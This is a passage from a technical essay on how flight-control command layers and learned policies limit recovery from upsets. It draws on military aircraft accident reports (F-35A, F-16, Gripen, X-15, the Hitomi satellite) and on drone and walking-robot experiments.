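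The stabilisers had travelled all the way to one stop, so they could evidently move, and nose-up authority was still available, but the command layer did not use it. Integrator windup would leave a similar trace, though the published finding does not establish whether it contributed. The jet was well above flying speed, so a nose-up stabiliser command could plausibly have got it airborne again.

The board nevertheless listed the landing speed first among the causes. It named the helmet display, the oxygen system and poor training as contributing factors. At a normal speed the jet would probably not have bounced, and the fault in the control logic might have gone undetected for years.

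The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2023) describes an accident at Hill Air Force Base in Utah on 19 October 2022 that began with errors in air data, the measurements of airspeed and of the direction from which the air meets the aircraft. Four jets were returning from an uneventful training flight, with the third jet one nautical mile behind the first. On final approach, the third jet flew through the wake of the aircraft ahead. Its pilot felt only a slight rumbling, but the disturbed air caused erratic inputs to the air data software, which then sent incorrect outputs to the flight controls.

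An Air Force F-35A banked sharply when its pilot tried to abort a landing in Utah, according to Defense News' *Software glitch during turbulence caused Air Force F-35 crash in Utah* (2023). He selected full afterburner, but the aircraft was low, slow and flying partly sideways. He ejected with minor injuries. Air Combat Command's official summary, *ACC Releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-35A Crash in Utah*, states that the manual controls did not respond correctly to his inputs.

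A control law needs air data because the moment from a given control surface deflection grows with the square of airspeed. If the computers register 200 knots when the true speed is 150, the deflection they command produces only 56% of the intended moment. If they register 150 knots when the true speed is 200, it produces 178%, which may be enough to make the aircraft oscillate. In both cases, the layer commands a deflection that would be right at a different speed. Spare sensors can cover for one broken probe, but a wake can disturb the air at several probes at once.

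A wingman had been told that wake turbulence procedures were in effect at Hill but had not passed this on. The pilot did not leave the extra distance that the procedures required behind the aircraft ahead, which the board's president named as a significant contributing factor. The procedures exist mainly to protect pilots from a sudden roll close to the ground, not to prevent corrupted air data. Most of the F-35 pilots whom the board interviewed met wake turbulence regularly, and nobody knew of an earlier case in which it had corrupted the air data with such results.

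The board's president concluded that there was no opportunity to regain controlled flight. That conclusion applies to the aircraft after it had departed controlled flight, and it could still have been recoverable when the air data first went wrong. If so, the translation failed first, and that failure put the jet in a state from which it could not recover.

Ice in the landing gear caused the loss at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska on 28 January 2025. Each leg contains a shock strut, a telescoping tube that the weight of the aircraft compresses, so a compressed strut indicates that the aircraft is on the ground. Investigators later found that water made up about a third of the hydraulic fluid in the nose strut and the right main strut.

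After take-off, the nose gear did not retract fully, and when the pilot lowered it again, the wheel jammed at an angle. He spent about 50 minutes on a conference call with engineers from Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, and made two touch-and-go landings to try to straighten the wheel. The main struts then failed to extend fully after the wheels left the runway. The sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground, so the computers switched to the on-ground control law. The jet became uncontrollable in the air, and the pilot ejected.

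After a full-stop landing, the on-ground law would have been controlling an aircraft that was actually on the ground. Lockheed Martin had warned in a maintenance newsletter nine months earlier that these sensors could cause control problems in extreme cold. The board concluded that the people on the call would probably have advised a full-stop landing or a controlled ejection instead of a second touch-and-go if they had consulted the newsletter. It also faulted the hydraulic servicing and the oversight of hazardous materials at the base.

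Describing a layer as u = k(x, c) assumes that it has the true state x, but a real layer has only an estimate, x̂, and sends k(x̂, c). At Hill and Eielson the estimate was false. A perfect control law with the same estimate would have failed too, and a neural network in the same place might have as well. A better estimate was possible at Eielson, at least in principle, because airspeed and height can show that an aircraft is flying even when every strut is compressed.

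### The F-16 deep stall and the manual override

An F-16, an older fly-by-wire fighter, once got stuck in the air during testing because its command layer blocked the movement needed to free it. A former F-16 programme manager, who later flew test aircraft for Airbus, described the episode in a talk at a Flight Test Safety Committee workshop.

The layer contains a limiter on angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Flight tests showed that at about 29 degrees the aircraft lost its natural tendency to point into the airflow, so the engineers set the limit at about 25 degrees. Up to 15 degrees, the pilot's stick commands a load in multiples of gravity, to a maximum of 9. Above that angle, the limiter reduces the available load as the angle rises, until pulling harder has no further effect. The layer also removes all rudder travel by 26 degrees and reduces the roll rate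 at high angles. The horizontal tail helps control both roll and pitch, and the designers reserved its movement for pitch, much as a drone's mixer can favour one torque over another.

To see how the aircraft behaved beyond the limit, test pilots climbed with the nose 80 degrees up, began a full-stick roll at 180 knots and let the aircraft lose its airspeed near 35,000 feet. The aircraft then fell at a very high angle of attack, and should have come down upright with its wings level. On one flight it stayed balanced at that high angle, a condition called a deep stall. The pilot could not recover with the controls and had to use the recovery parachute.

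In this condition the angle of attack is far above the limit, so the limiter commands the horizontal tail to pitch the nose down whatever the pilot does. Pushing the stick forward only commands what the tail is already doing, and the limiter suppresses the nose-up command from pulling it back. Yet the recordings showed a slight pitch response as the pilot moved the stick repeatedly forward and back. The engineers added a manual pitch override, a switch that lets the pilot control the horizontal tail directly and deflect it further.

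A simplified model explains why a pilot would want to raise the nose of an aircraft stuck in a stall. In the model, the nose swings about a middle angle like a weight on a spring. Suppose full nose-down tail holds the nose 5 degrees below the middle, full nose-up tail holds it 5 degrees above, and the aircraft escapes if the nose gets 15 degrees below. With the tail held nose-down, the nose rests at 5 degrees below, short of the escape point. If the pilot then applies full nose-up tail, the nose swings about the point 5 degrees above the middle and, without damping, reaches 15 degrees above. Applying full nose-down tail at that moment makes the nose swing down 20 degrees to its new centre and 20 degrees beyond, to 25 degrees below the middle, which is 10 degrees past the escape point.

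Recovery begins with a nose-up movement, which looks like the wrong direction. The tail can produce this movement, but not while a limiter holds the tail nose-down. In the notation used earlier, the stalled aircraft is in R but outside R_L, and the override enlarges R_L.

The F-16 deep stall is better evidence than most accidents because pilots could repeat both the stall and the recovery. Instructors later took operational pilots up, put the aircraft into a deep stall and let them recover with the override, without a special parachute on board. The speaker called the manoeuvre "very very repeatable".

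The limiter was useful because it kept pilots away from angles of attack at which the aircraft could swing sideways out of control. One early weakness was that its limits, which were right for a lighter configuration, were too loose for a heavily loaded aircraft. The pilot of an F-16 with heavy stores under its wings pulled up and rolled towards defending fighters, lost control and ejected. The engineers then added a second setting with lower limits on angle of attack and load factor for such aircraft. The pilot now has to choose the setting that matches what the aircraft is carrying.

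### Gripen, X-15 and Hitomi

The first prototype of the Swedish JAS 39 Gripen fighter crashed on its sixth flight, in February 1989, while landing in gusty wind. The talk to the Flight Test Safety Committee presents the film of the crash as an example of saturated controls and pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections take effect so late that they reinforce the motion they should stop. The film shows the small forward wings moving hard, but the elevons at the rear, which also control pitch, are not visible, so the film alone cannot establish which surfaces had reached a limit.

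Rate limiting makes this kind of oscillation much worse. Suppose a pilot moves the stick smoothly back and forth once every two seconds, and the control law commands a surface deflection of 20 degrees each way. To follow that command, the surface would have to reach a peak rate of about 63 degrees per second. If it can move at only 20 degrees per second, it travels 10 degrees each way and lags the command by a third of a second, which is a sixth of a cycle, or 60 degrees of phase. For part of every cycle, the surface is still moving one way after the pilot has commanded the other. The lag is about as large as the phase margin that Menner and Lavretsky calculated for their aircraft with no limit active. A pilot who reacts with larger and faster movements increases the lag further.

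The same pilot lost a production Gripen during a flying display over Stockholm in August 1993 and ejected. Investigators blamed his large, rapid stick movements combined with a control law that amplified rapid inputs. Together they drove the control surfaces to their rate limits. A pilot has no direct sense of how fast the surfaces can travel, so the stick movements were not simply a bad command. Saab, the manufacturer, later introduced a rate limiter with phase compensation, which makes the surfaces reverse sooner when the pilot reverses the stick, although their maximum speed is unchanged.

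The X-15, an American rocket aircraft, had a command layer that adjusted its own gain in flight. The aircraft's control surfaces had little effect in the thin air near the top of a flight and a strong effect in the thicker air below, so a fixed gain would not suit both. The control system raised the gain until a small oscillation appeared and lowered it when the oscillation became too large, which kept the corrections as strong as the aircraft could tolerate.

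On 15 November 1967, Michael Adams flew the third X-15 to about 266,000 feet. An electrical disturbance degraded the control system, and the aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin and was diving upside down near 118,000 feet, high enough in principle to roll upright and pull out. But the control system had begun a strong pitch oscillation and did not reduce its gain as the air thickened. The loads exceeded 15 g, and the aircraft broke up near 65,000 feet, killing Adams.

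Dynamic pressure, which sets the force on the control surfaces, rose roughly eightfold between those two heights, according to a calculation from the standard atmosphere and the reported speeds. A gain that had suited the top of the dive was therefore far too high near the bottom. The control surfaces could move only at a limited rate, and following the oscillation used most of it, leaving little for pulling out of the dive. In terms of the earlier mechanisms, a wrong mapping used up the control authority the pilot needed.

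The accident board attributed the original loss of control to distraction, misreading of an instrument and possibly vertigo, with the electrical disturbance adding to Adams's workload. His cockpit indicator could show different quantities in the same place, and he apparently mistook one for another. These errors explain how the X-15 entered the spin, but not why it broke up after he recovered.

Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray satellite with no pilot, broke up on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. JAXA, the Japanese space agency, found that after a planned turn the attitude software wrongly estimated that the satellite was rotating at about 21.7 degrees an hour, when it was still. The software tried to stop this rotation with the reaction wheels, heavy spinning discs that turn a satellite when they change speed, and this made the satellite rotate. Magnetic devices that should have removed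 momentum from the wheels could not do so properly, and the wheels approached their limit.

The software then switched to a backup mode that was meant to stop the rotation with thrusters. Operators had uploaded new thruster parameters about four weeks earlier, because extending a long instrument boom had changed the spacecraft's mass distribution. The parameters were wrong, and nobody had checked them adequately. The thrusters instead sped up the rotation until the solar panels and the boom broke off.

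The simplest way for feedback to amplify an error is to have the wrong sign. If ω is the rotation rate, a correction of −Kω slows the rotation. If the controller assumes the wrong sign for the thrusters' effect, the correction becomes +Kω and the rotation grows exponentially. JAXA's reconstruction makes this one of the better-established cases of a command layer failing to turn a goal into the right actuator commands. The satellite was intact and turning slowly when the thrusters took over, so suitable firings would very probably have saved it. The fault lay in the backup mode, which had apparently never been used with those parameters before.

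### What an accident report leaves open

Accident reports cover flights that ended in a loss, so they are poor evidence of how often a mechanism occurs. An aircraft that recovers from a brief conflict between the pilot's input and the control law and lands normally produces no accident report, and perhaps no report at all. According to Defense News, the jet at Hill was the second Air Force F-35A destroyed in an accident since the type began flying in 2012. Such a conflict played a part in both losses, but they don't show that most control-law faults destroy aircraft or that most F-35A emergencies involve such a fault.

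Aviation Week's *Wake Turbulence Caused 2022 F-35 Crash, Investigation Shows* reports the Hill board's finding that this was the first time in 600,000 flight hours that turbulence had affected the F-35's air data system. If such events occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about one per 24 million hours to one per 108,000 hours. We can infer little from this range about the risk in a given wake, because the number of wakes the fleet flew through is unknown. The rate per flight hour could be low simply because pilots usually keep their distance from other aircraft.

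At Hill, the president of the board reached his conclusion by a "preponderance of the evidence", which means he judged it more likely than not. An investigation can meet that standard for what happened without establishing what would have happened under another control law. Recordings capture only how the pilot responded to the aircraft as it actually behaved. With a different command layer, the aircraft would have moved differently after the first fraction of a second, and the pilot would have responded to that different motion.

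In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell into a steep dive near San Francisco. The crew recovered by pulling an estimated 5.5 times gravity, more than twice the design limit. Critics of protective flight controls argued that a hard limit on load would have prevented the recovery. Airbus replied that an A320's protections would have kept it level, so it would never have entered the dive. Both claims may well be right, because the effect of the protections depends on when they are introduced. The critics imagined adding them at the bottom of the dive, while Airbus imagined having them before the upset began.

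Investigators can test both versions in simulation if they have a good enough model of the aircraft. Such a model is hard to build for the extreme angles that matter here, because aircraft seldom fly at them and test data are scarce. The F-16 engineers needed a piloted flight to find the deep stall, even after more than 200 visits to the wind tunnel.

All these investigators could also inspect a specific part of the control system, whether a landing-gear signal, a control mode, a gain or a table of thruster parameters, and an engineer could explain what it was supposed to do. A learned command layer would leave the same recording of inputs and outputs, but it might have no single part to correct.

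### Evidence that protected controls prevent accidents

Protective flight controls prevent some accidents, but prevented accidents are hard to count. The Airbus veteran who described the F-16 also showed the Flight Test Safety Committee workshop a chart of fatal accident rates up to about 2010, comparing Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft with its older conventional wide-body models, the A300, A310 and A300-600. The rate for the conventional aircraft was fairly flat, while the fly-by-wire rate fell sharply as those aircraft accumulated flights, after a few early A320 accidents. He called this the true value of protective flight controls.

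The trend is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence for the protections than he suggested. The fly-by-wire aircraft were newer and had different engines, cockpit displays, warning systems and routes. Training also improved over the same decades. The chart covers all fatal accidents, whereas limits on angle of attack and bank should mainly reduce losses of control. The speaker had also worked for the manufacturer. A better comparison would look at loss-of-control accidents in aircraft of similar age and service, with and without the protections.

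His account of military aircraft has the same difficulty. When he flew the F-4, an older fighter that needs careful handling at high angles of attack, loss-of-control accidents happened about every two months. He describes the F-16's record over 40 years as excellent. That is evidence that its limiter helps, but the F-16 also has better aerodynamics. In the same talk, he says the T-38 trainer, which has no fly-by-wire controls, also has an excellent record, and he credits its shape, including a large fin, a small rudder and engines close to the centreline. A layer that keeps the pilot out of dangerous states can therefore prevent loss of control, but so can an airframe that does not easily reach them.

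A flight test gives more direct evidence of a benefit from the protections, which let pilots pull the stick fully back without stalling. After an American Airlines aircraft hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, three pilots, including the speaker, flew an Airbus A330 in 1999 to compare escape manoeuvres. With the stick fully back, the nose rose at about 6 degrees per second and the aircraft returned to its starting height after 5.3 seconds. With a pull-up of about 3 degrees per second, which airlines were recommending for all aircraft types, it took 7.8 seconds. By then, the aircraft in the faster manoeuvre was 115 feet higher.

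In this test the layer helped by restricting what the pilot could command. Without a limiter, a pilot may have to pull gently to avoid stalling the wing. With one, the pilot can immediately command the maximum, which the layer determines. The slow pilot of the toppling machine benefited from a restrictive layer in much the same way.

The A320 that landed on the Hudson River in January 2009, after birds had disabled both engines, shows both the benefit and the drawback of angle-of-attack protection. In the last 150 feet, the aircraft was slow enough for this protection to become active. American investigators found that the captain could pull the stick fully back without risking a stall, but that the same control features kept the aircraft from reaching the maximum angle of attack that its normal control law otherwise allows. A slightly higher angle might have softened the impact, but a stall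 close to the water could have been far worse.

A protection also helps only while it is active and has correct measurements. During an A330 test flight at Toulouse in 1994, the crew simulated an engine failure just after take-off. The pilot had raised the nose to 25 degrees instead of the normal 15 to 18, and the autopilot switched to a mode for levelling off at a chosen height. Airbus had not realised that this mode lacked angle-of-attack protection. The aircraft stalled, and the captain recovered too low to avoid the ground. Everyone on board died.

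A protective layer that acts on a false measurement can be worse than no protection. On Boeing's 737 MAX, MCAS lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that the angle of attack was too high. Its erroneous activation led to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots were trying to raise it, using authority that its designers had given it to prevent a stall.

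In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes on Air France flight 447, an A330, for about a minute, and the computers changed to a control law without angle-of-attack protection. The change kept them from acting on bad airspeed data, but it also allowed the confused crew to stall the aircraft. The crew held the stick back, and the airliner fell into the Atlantic at an angle of attack of about 40 degrees. The control layer mostly carried out a bad command as requested, but it also contributed by moving the whole horizontal stabiliser to its nose-up limit in response to the long pull on the stick.

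A United Airlines test pilot studied the published recordings and was concerned that the stabiliser had not moved when the crew briefly relaxed the stick. Airbus had more detailed data, which showed the stabiliser leaving its stop. The speaker still thought that a design that let it reach that limit was probably wrong.

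## Experiments in which a learned policy sends commands to a conventional controller

Drone researchers can compare command layers more directly than accident investigators, who cannot repeat a flight with a different layer. The researchers train several policies for the same task and change only the kind of command each policy sends. Most of these experiments measure how accurately or how fast a drone flies, which is related to, but different from, its ability to regain a safe state.

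### One task, three kinds of command

All the policies in the 2022 drone benchmark by Kaufmann and colleagues output four numbers, fifty times a second. One group sent a velocity and a yaw rate, another sent total thrust and body rates, and a third set the thrust of each rotor directly, with no command layer in between. All three groups used the same observations, network design and learning algorithm, and trained on the same set of more than 600 flight paths. The benchmark also included two conventional model-predictive controllers, which repeatedly use a model of the drone to plan the next stretch of flight and carry out only the start of each plan. One of these controllers sent total thrust and body rates, and the other sent rotor thrusts.

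The test flights ranged from a hover to a racing track that requires more than 3 g. Kaufmann and colleagues ran them first in the simulation used for training, then in one with more detailed aerodynamics and a 20-millisecond delay. For the second simulation, they randomized mass, inertia, gravity and drag during training, but not delay. The table gives the average distance from the intended path in centimetres.

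| Controller and its commands | Hover, exact model | Fastest track, exact model | Hover, changed model and delay | Fastest track, changed model and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, velocity | 7.0 | 197.9 | 6.7 | 176.7 |
| Learned, thrust and body rates | 0.6 | 12.3 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Learned, rotor thrusts | 1.0 | 9.2 | 11.3 | crash |
| Predictive, thrust and body rates | 0.2 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
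| Predictive, rotor thrusts | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | crash |

With an exact model, learned policies that used the rate controller had about three centimetres more tracking error on the fastest track than policies that set rotor thrusts directly. With a wrong model and a delay, the policies that used the rate controller finished where those that set rotor thrusts crashed. The latter were recorded as crashing on all four of the fastest tracks, but Kaufmann and colleagues recorded a crash if any of the ten policies in a group crashed, so some of the others may have finished.

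The predictive controller that set rotor thrusts also crashed on two of the tracks, so the weakness is not limited to neural networks. Delay is a likely reason. On the fastest track the drone rotates at up to 11.6 radians per second, or about 13 degrees in 20 milliseconds. An onboard rate controller can use the gyroscope to correct an error in that rotation at once, but a remote controller that sets rotor thrusts corrects it late. On the real drone, the radio link added 60 milliseconds of delay, and Kaufmann and colleagues could not fly the rotor-thrust policies at all. The policies that commanded thrust and body rates flew at more than 45 km/h and stayed within 53 centimetres of a racing path on average. The predictive controller was more accurate, staying within 20 centimetres through the same interface.

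The velocity policies transferred well but flew nearly two metres off the path. The motors were capable of flying that path, so the error arose between the goal and the motors. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute it to the interface, because a velocity command does not represent what the drone can physically do. This hardly counts as a failure of recovery, since every test path lay within the drone's limits and the range of the training paths, and a drone two metres off course can still be flying safely.

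### Direct motor control since 2022

Kaufmann and colleagues report that, before the 2022 benchmark, policies that set rotor thrusts had stayed below 4 metres per second on real drones. In *SkyDreamer*, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) report speeds of 21 metres per second and accelerations of 6 g with a network that commands the motors directly. The network receives a simplified camera image showing which pixels belong to racing gates, the rotation rates from the gyroscope, the measured rotor speeds and a plan of the next few gates. It sends four motor commands 90 times a second.

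The network runs on the drone itself, so there is no radio delay. The training simulation includes motor lag and random disturbances to the forces, moments and motor commands. These choices address much of what went wrong in 2022, and the earlier crashes now seem to have resulted more from delay and incomplete training than from direct motor control itself. Verraest and colleagues report that a network commanding the motors directly outperformed human world-champion pilots at the 2025 A2RL x DCL Autonomous Drone Championship, with conventional software estimating the drone's position and motion. The first learned system to beat champion racers, in 2023, commanded total thrust and body rates instead.

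Verraest and colleagues argue that direct control simplifies modelling, because a motor's response is easier to capture than the behaviour of an inner-loop controller. The argument for an inner loop, which seems to contradict this, is that it hides errors in the motor model. That argument is strongest in the middle of the operating range. Near saturation, the loop adds behaviour of its own, such as windup and the mixer's priorities, which the simulation must also reproduce.

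The race victory does not establish which effect is larger, because the winning drone differed from its human opponents in much more than its command interface. In a more direct comparison by Ferede and colleagues, fully neural controllers outperformed layered ones trained under comparable conditions, according to Verraest and colleagues. This result supports direct control for racing speed, but not necessarily for recovering from a collision or a gust.

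Without a command layer, every recoverable state remains recoverable, so R_L equals R, but training can still restrict the motor commands. The first policies that Verraest and colleagues trained tended to switch the motors fully on or fully off, which worked in simulation but would have overheated or burned out real motors. The team therefore added a small penalty for changes in the motor commands during training. A conventional layer would have protected the motors with a rate limit that an engineer could read and lift in an emergency. The penalty instead teaches the policy to avoid abrupt changes. The policy can still reverse thrust suddenly, but it may not do so when the drone needs it.

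The network also adjusts its path as the battery drains. Verraest and colleagues trained its internal model to reproduce physical quantities from the simulator, including position, velocity and the highest rotor speed that the motors can reach. An engineer can therefore read out the network's estimate of its remaining control authority. After a crash, that estimate could help to show whether the policy had the motors' limits wrong or had them right and still gave bad commands.

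Many newer policies keep the command layer. In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy commands total thrust and body rates, and receives its last 32 observations, including its previous commands, to help it cope with delays. In principle, a policy could also use such a history to detect that the layer has stopped delivering the commanded thrust and body rates. A policy labeled "end-to-end" can still send its commands through a conventional layer. The policy in *Physics-Aware End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Control with Actuator Dynamics* (2026) outputs a total thrust and three torques, which a mixer turns into rotor speeds.

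### More thrust, and knowledge of the battery

Sánchez Roncero and colleagues tested what a policy gains when the layer below it keeps less in reserve. The firmware's thrust limit and motor desaturation constrain their 38-gram drone, and so does the battery, because thrust at full power depends on its voltage. In their fitted model, rotor speed at full power varies with voltage to the power of 0.8, so a drop from 4.2 to 3.7 volts reduces the speed by about 10%. If thrust grows with the square of speed, it falls by about 18%. The firmware compensates for falling voltage by driving the motors harder, but only until they reach full power.

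The three policies in the hardware comparison all sent total thrust and rotation commands fifty times a second, and the firmware controlled the motors. The "Stock" policy could request up to 0.732 newtons of thrust, the default limit, and "High" could request up to 0.916 newtons. "High-V" had the same limit as "High" and also received the battery voltage, smoothed over ten seconds. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues trained all three with a simulated battery and the firmware's saturation.

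One task was to follow a circle with a radius of one metre. A drone of mass m that flies a level circle of radius r at speed v needs a thrust of at least

T = m√(g² + (v²/r)²).

For this drone, T is 0.57 newtons at 3.36 metres per second, 0.67 at 3.84 and 0.73 at 4.08. The stock limit leaves an ample margin at the lowest speed, about 0.06 newtons at the middle speed and almost none at the highest. The drone needs that margin to overcome drag and correct its attitude. At 3.36 metres per second, all three policies tracked the circle to within about four centimetres. Their performance differed at 3.84 metres per second and in a race through twelve virtual gates, where each policy chose its own path and speed.

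| | Stock | High | High-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle error at 3.84 m/s (cm) | 14.26 | 8.53 | 7.23 |
| Time for 20 laps (s) | 106.22 | 99.76 | 95.24 |

On the circle, the higher limit reduced the error by 40%, and adding the voltage input reduced the remaining error by 15.3%, for a total reduction of 49%. In the race, the higher limit saved 6.1% of the time and the voltage input a further 4.5%. Most of the improvement on the circle came with the higher limit, while the voltage input contributed about two fifths of the seconds saved in the race. These shares depend on the order in which the changes were made. No policy in the hardware comparison had the voltage input with the stock limit, so any benefit that needs both changes counts towards the voltage input.

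At 4.08 metres per second, the High policy tracked the circle worse than Stock, although it could request 25% more thrust. High-V was still the best of the three. When Sánchez Roncero and colleagues replayed the High flights through their model, they found that the real drone had more motor saturation and lower thrust requests than the simulation. They were not certain of the cause, but list the history stored in the controller as one candidate. At least in this case, being able to request more thrust near the limit hurt a policy that could not tell how much the battery would support.

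They also checked that the policy used the voltage. A constant voltage as the extra input gave almost no benefit, so a larger network input alone does not explain the gain. In another simulated test, they gave High-V a voltage recording that did not match the battery's actual condition. With a full battery and a recording from a drained one, the error on the circle rose substantially. In the race, the wrong recording increased lap time by 1.84% on a drained battery and barely changed it on a full one.

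Two details complicate the authority comparison in the table. The setting that raised the thrust limit for High and High-V also made the rate controller's corrections a quarter larger. The training method may also have put Stock at a disadvantage. It uses a second network, which the drone does not carry in flight, to predict future reward, and in the main comparison this network received the simulated battery's internal state as an input. That information improved the average performance of every high-authority variant but made Stock worse. A Stock policy trained without it might have narrowed the gap.

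All 27 races finished without a crash, so they reveal little about recovery. Before any flight, the researchers had also excluded policies that failed in 1% or more of simulated runs. The two thrust limits do allow a rough calculation of how the stock limit could affect recovery in an emergency. If the drone is level and falling at 5 metres per second, and the motors deliver the full command at once, it can decelerate at 9.5 m/s² under the stock limit and needs 1.32 metres to stop. Under the higher limit it needs 0.87 metres. From a height of one metre, the drone would therefore stop in time under the higher limit but hit the ground under the stock limit, even with the same motors. The limit that slows a lap can thus also make a fall unrecoverable, but only a test that begins with the drone falling would measure how often this happens.

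### A learned supervisor above an autopilot

*Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* (Iscan and Temiz, 2026) keeps a fixed-wing aircraft's conventional autopilot and adds a learned supervisor that can alter its references. At each decision, the supervisor can change the commanded airspeed by 2 metres per second, the altitude by 10 metres or the heading by 3 degrees, in either direction, or leave the command unchanged. All the results come from simulation.

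The experiment compared the plain autopilot with two supervisors. The simpler one keeps a table of the expected reward for each change to the command in each situation, and updates it in flight. The other adds a hand-designed estimate of each change's effects and a filter that removes risky changes. Both supervisors receive the load on the aircraft and a measure of how close its actuators are to saturation. When either is high, they can only leave the command unchanged, raise the commanded speed or lower the commanded altitude. This information gives a supervisor at least a chance to stop issuing commands that require control authority the aircraft no longer has. However, the filter's safety has not been proven, so it provides much weaker assurance than a reference governor whose conditions hold.

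Over 20 missions of 45 to 60 seconds, the root-mean-square distance from the intended path averaged 338.6 metres with the plain autopilot, 88.8 metres with the simpler supervisor and 44.8 metres with the filtered one. The medians were 170.7 metres for the autopilot and 0.8 metres for both supervisors, so the supervisors performed about equally in a typical mission. Most of the difference in their averages came from two missions with strong wind, in which the simpler one went several hundred metres off course. The supervisors improved path tracking, but the airspeed error rose from 10.5 to about 15 metres per second.

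The improvement is harder to attribute to the altered commands. Whenever a supervisor was in use, Iscan and Temiz also enabled a helper, absent from the plain autopilot, that could adjust the throttle, the pitch command and the elevator. The supervisors kept learning during the scored missions, and each controller flew each mission once. The plain autopilot stayed slightly closer to the path in a separate set of 1,000 eight-second flights per controller, and in a single 60-second combat-style run. Iscan and Temiz disclose all of this and claim a benefit only for long missions in strong disturbances, which seems about right.

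Even in those missions, the plain autopilot's large error need not mean that it failed to carry out its commands. The autopilot controls the direction in which the nose points, not the direction in which the aircraft moves over the ground, so in a crosswind it can follow its heading command perfectly and still drift off the path. At the simulated aircraft's nominal speed of 140 metres per second, a crosswind of about 7 metres per second would carry it some 440 metres sideways in a minute, unless the nose were turned 3 degrees into the wind. To the extent that the supervisor corrects such drift, it is giving a better command to an autopilot that was already following its commands.

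The study does record time spent near the limits, measured as the share of samples with a load above 6 g or almost saturated actuators. This share fell from 0.48% with the plain autopilot to 0.33% with the filtered supervisor. But all three controllers tied on this measure in 16 of the 20 missions, so the reduction comes from at most four missions. The measure also counts an aircraft in steady level flight as safe, even if it is several hundred metres off course.

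### Recovery from a push with weakened thrusters

*Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (Mandralis, Murray and Gharib, 2025) came closer to measuring recovery. Its 5.5-kilogram robot flies like a quadrotor, tilts its rotors outwards near the ground and lands on wheels built around the rotors. At a tilt of 60 degrees only half the thrust points upwards, and full power just balances the weight. Beyond that angle the robot cannot hold its height, and any force it uses to correct a disturbance makes it sink faster.

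One experiment compared a learned policy with a model-predictive controller. Both set the speeds of the four rotors, so neither had a conventional rate controller or mixer below it. The learned policy also commanded how fast the rotors tilted, while the predictive controller received the tilt from a separate program. In one representative landing of each on the real robot, the learned policy touched down at 0.5 metres per second with a tilt of 65 degrees, and the predictive controller at 1.0 metre per second with a tilt of 60 degrees. The learned policy rolled more from side to side during the descent.

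Mandralis and colleagues tested recovery only in simulation. They pushed the descending robot sideways with forces of up to twice its maximum thrust, and measured how hard and how far from the target it landed. The learned policy recovered almost completely from pushes of up to about 1.25 to 1.5 times the maximum thrust and failed beyond that. This limit was at least 25 times the strongest push in its training. The predictive controller had no such sharp limit. It often reached the target, sometimes even after the stronger pushes, but also often hit the ground too hard.

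They then changed the strength of the four thrusters to 80, 90, 85 and 110% of normal without giving either controller the new values. Total thrust fell by about 9%, which lowers the maximum tilt at which the robot can hold its height from 60 to about 57 degrees. The imbalance also tends to turn the robot unless the controller corrects it. The learned policy still recovered from considerable pushes, although from a smaller range than before. The predictive controller failed in almost every case.

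This is evidence that a learned controller can recover where a conventional one fails, but the two controllers were not equally prepared. The policy had trained with a motor lag, a 20-millisecond delay, random pushes, and thrusters up to 20% stronger or weaker than normal, though all four always varied together. The predictive controller planned as if the motors responded instantly and the thrusters were healthy. Its failure resembles the wrong mapping on the toppling machine with the damaged actuator. Mandralis and colleagues expect that a predictive controller that estimated the damage would do much better. However, the learned policy transferred to the real robot only after they had added the motor lag and the delay to its training, whereas the predictive controller worked there without either.

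Unlike accident reports, the paired pushes also show whether a second controller recovers from the same state. If only the learned policy lands the simulated robot safely after a given push, the state after that push was recoverable, so physical limits do not explain the predictive controller's failure. The same reasoning applies to the learned policy's failure when only the predictive controller succeeds. The pushes from which at least one controller recovers give a lower bound on R.

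The same method could measure how much a command layer reduces a drone's ability to recover. One policy would control the drone through the layer, and another would command the same drone's motors directly. Both would train with the delays and saturation they will meet in flight. The experimenters would then start them from identical tilted, spinning or falling states and count how often each regains a level hover. States from which only the direct policy recovers might belong to R but not R_L, although imperfect training of the other policy could also explain some of them. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues already have much of what this test needs, including a simulator that reproduces the firmware's limits and some training runs that begin from disturbed states.

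## Experiments in which a learned policy carries out the commands

In most of the drone experiments, a neural network chose the commands and conventional software carried them out. On walking robots, the neural network usually carries out the commands. It moves the legs to match a speed set by a person with a joystick or by a short formula. No engineer wrote the network's limits into the software, so researchers have to find them by sending difficult commands and counting falls.

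### How a walking policy learns to follow a speed

The command is usually a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turn rate, all relative to the robot's own body. Training runs in simulation on thousands of copies of the robot. Each copy receives a command drawn at random from a fixed range, walks for a few seconds, and then receives another.

Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues (2025), in *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains*, trained 4,096 copies of TopA, a two-legged robot 70 centimetres tall. The policy receives the command, the body's velocity and rotation rate, the direction of gravity, the motor positions and speeds, and its own last output. Fifty times a second it outputs a target position for every motor. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller on each motor then computes the torque several thousand times a second:

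τ = K_p(q* − q) − K_d · dq/dt,

where q is the motor's position and q* its target. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, use K_p = 20 and K_d = 0.5 on a four-legged robot, so a joint at rest half a radian from its target receives 10 newton-metres. The leg may never reach the target, because the policy uses it mainly to request torque. The PD controller stores no error, so it cannot wind up, but a distant target can still saturate the motor. Maslennikov and colleagues discourage such targets with a penalty on the weights in the network's last layer, which may also leave some torque unused in an emergency.

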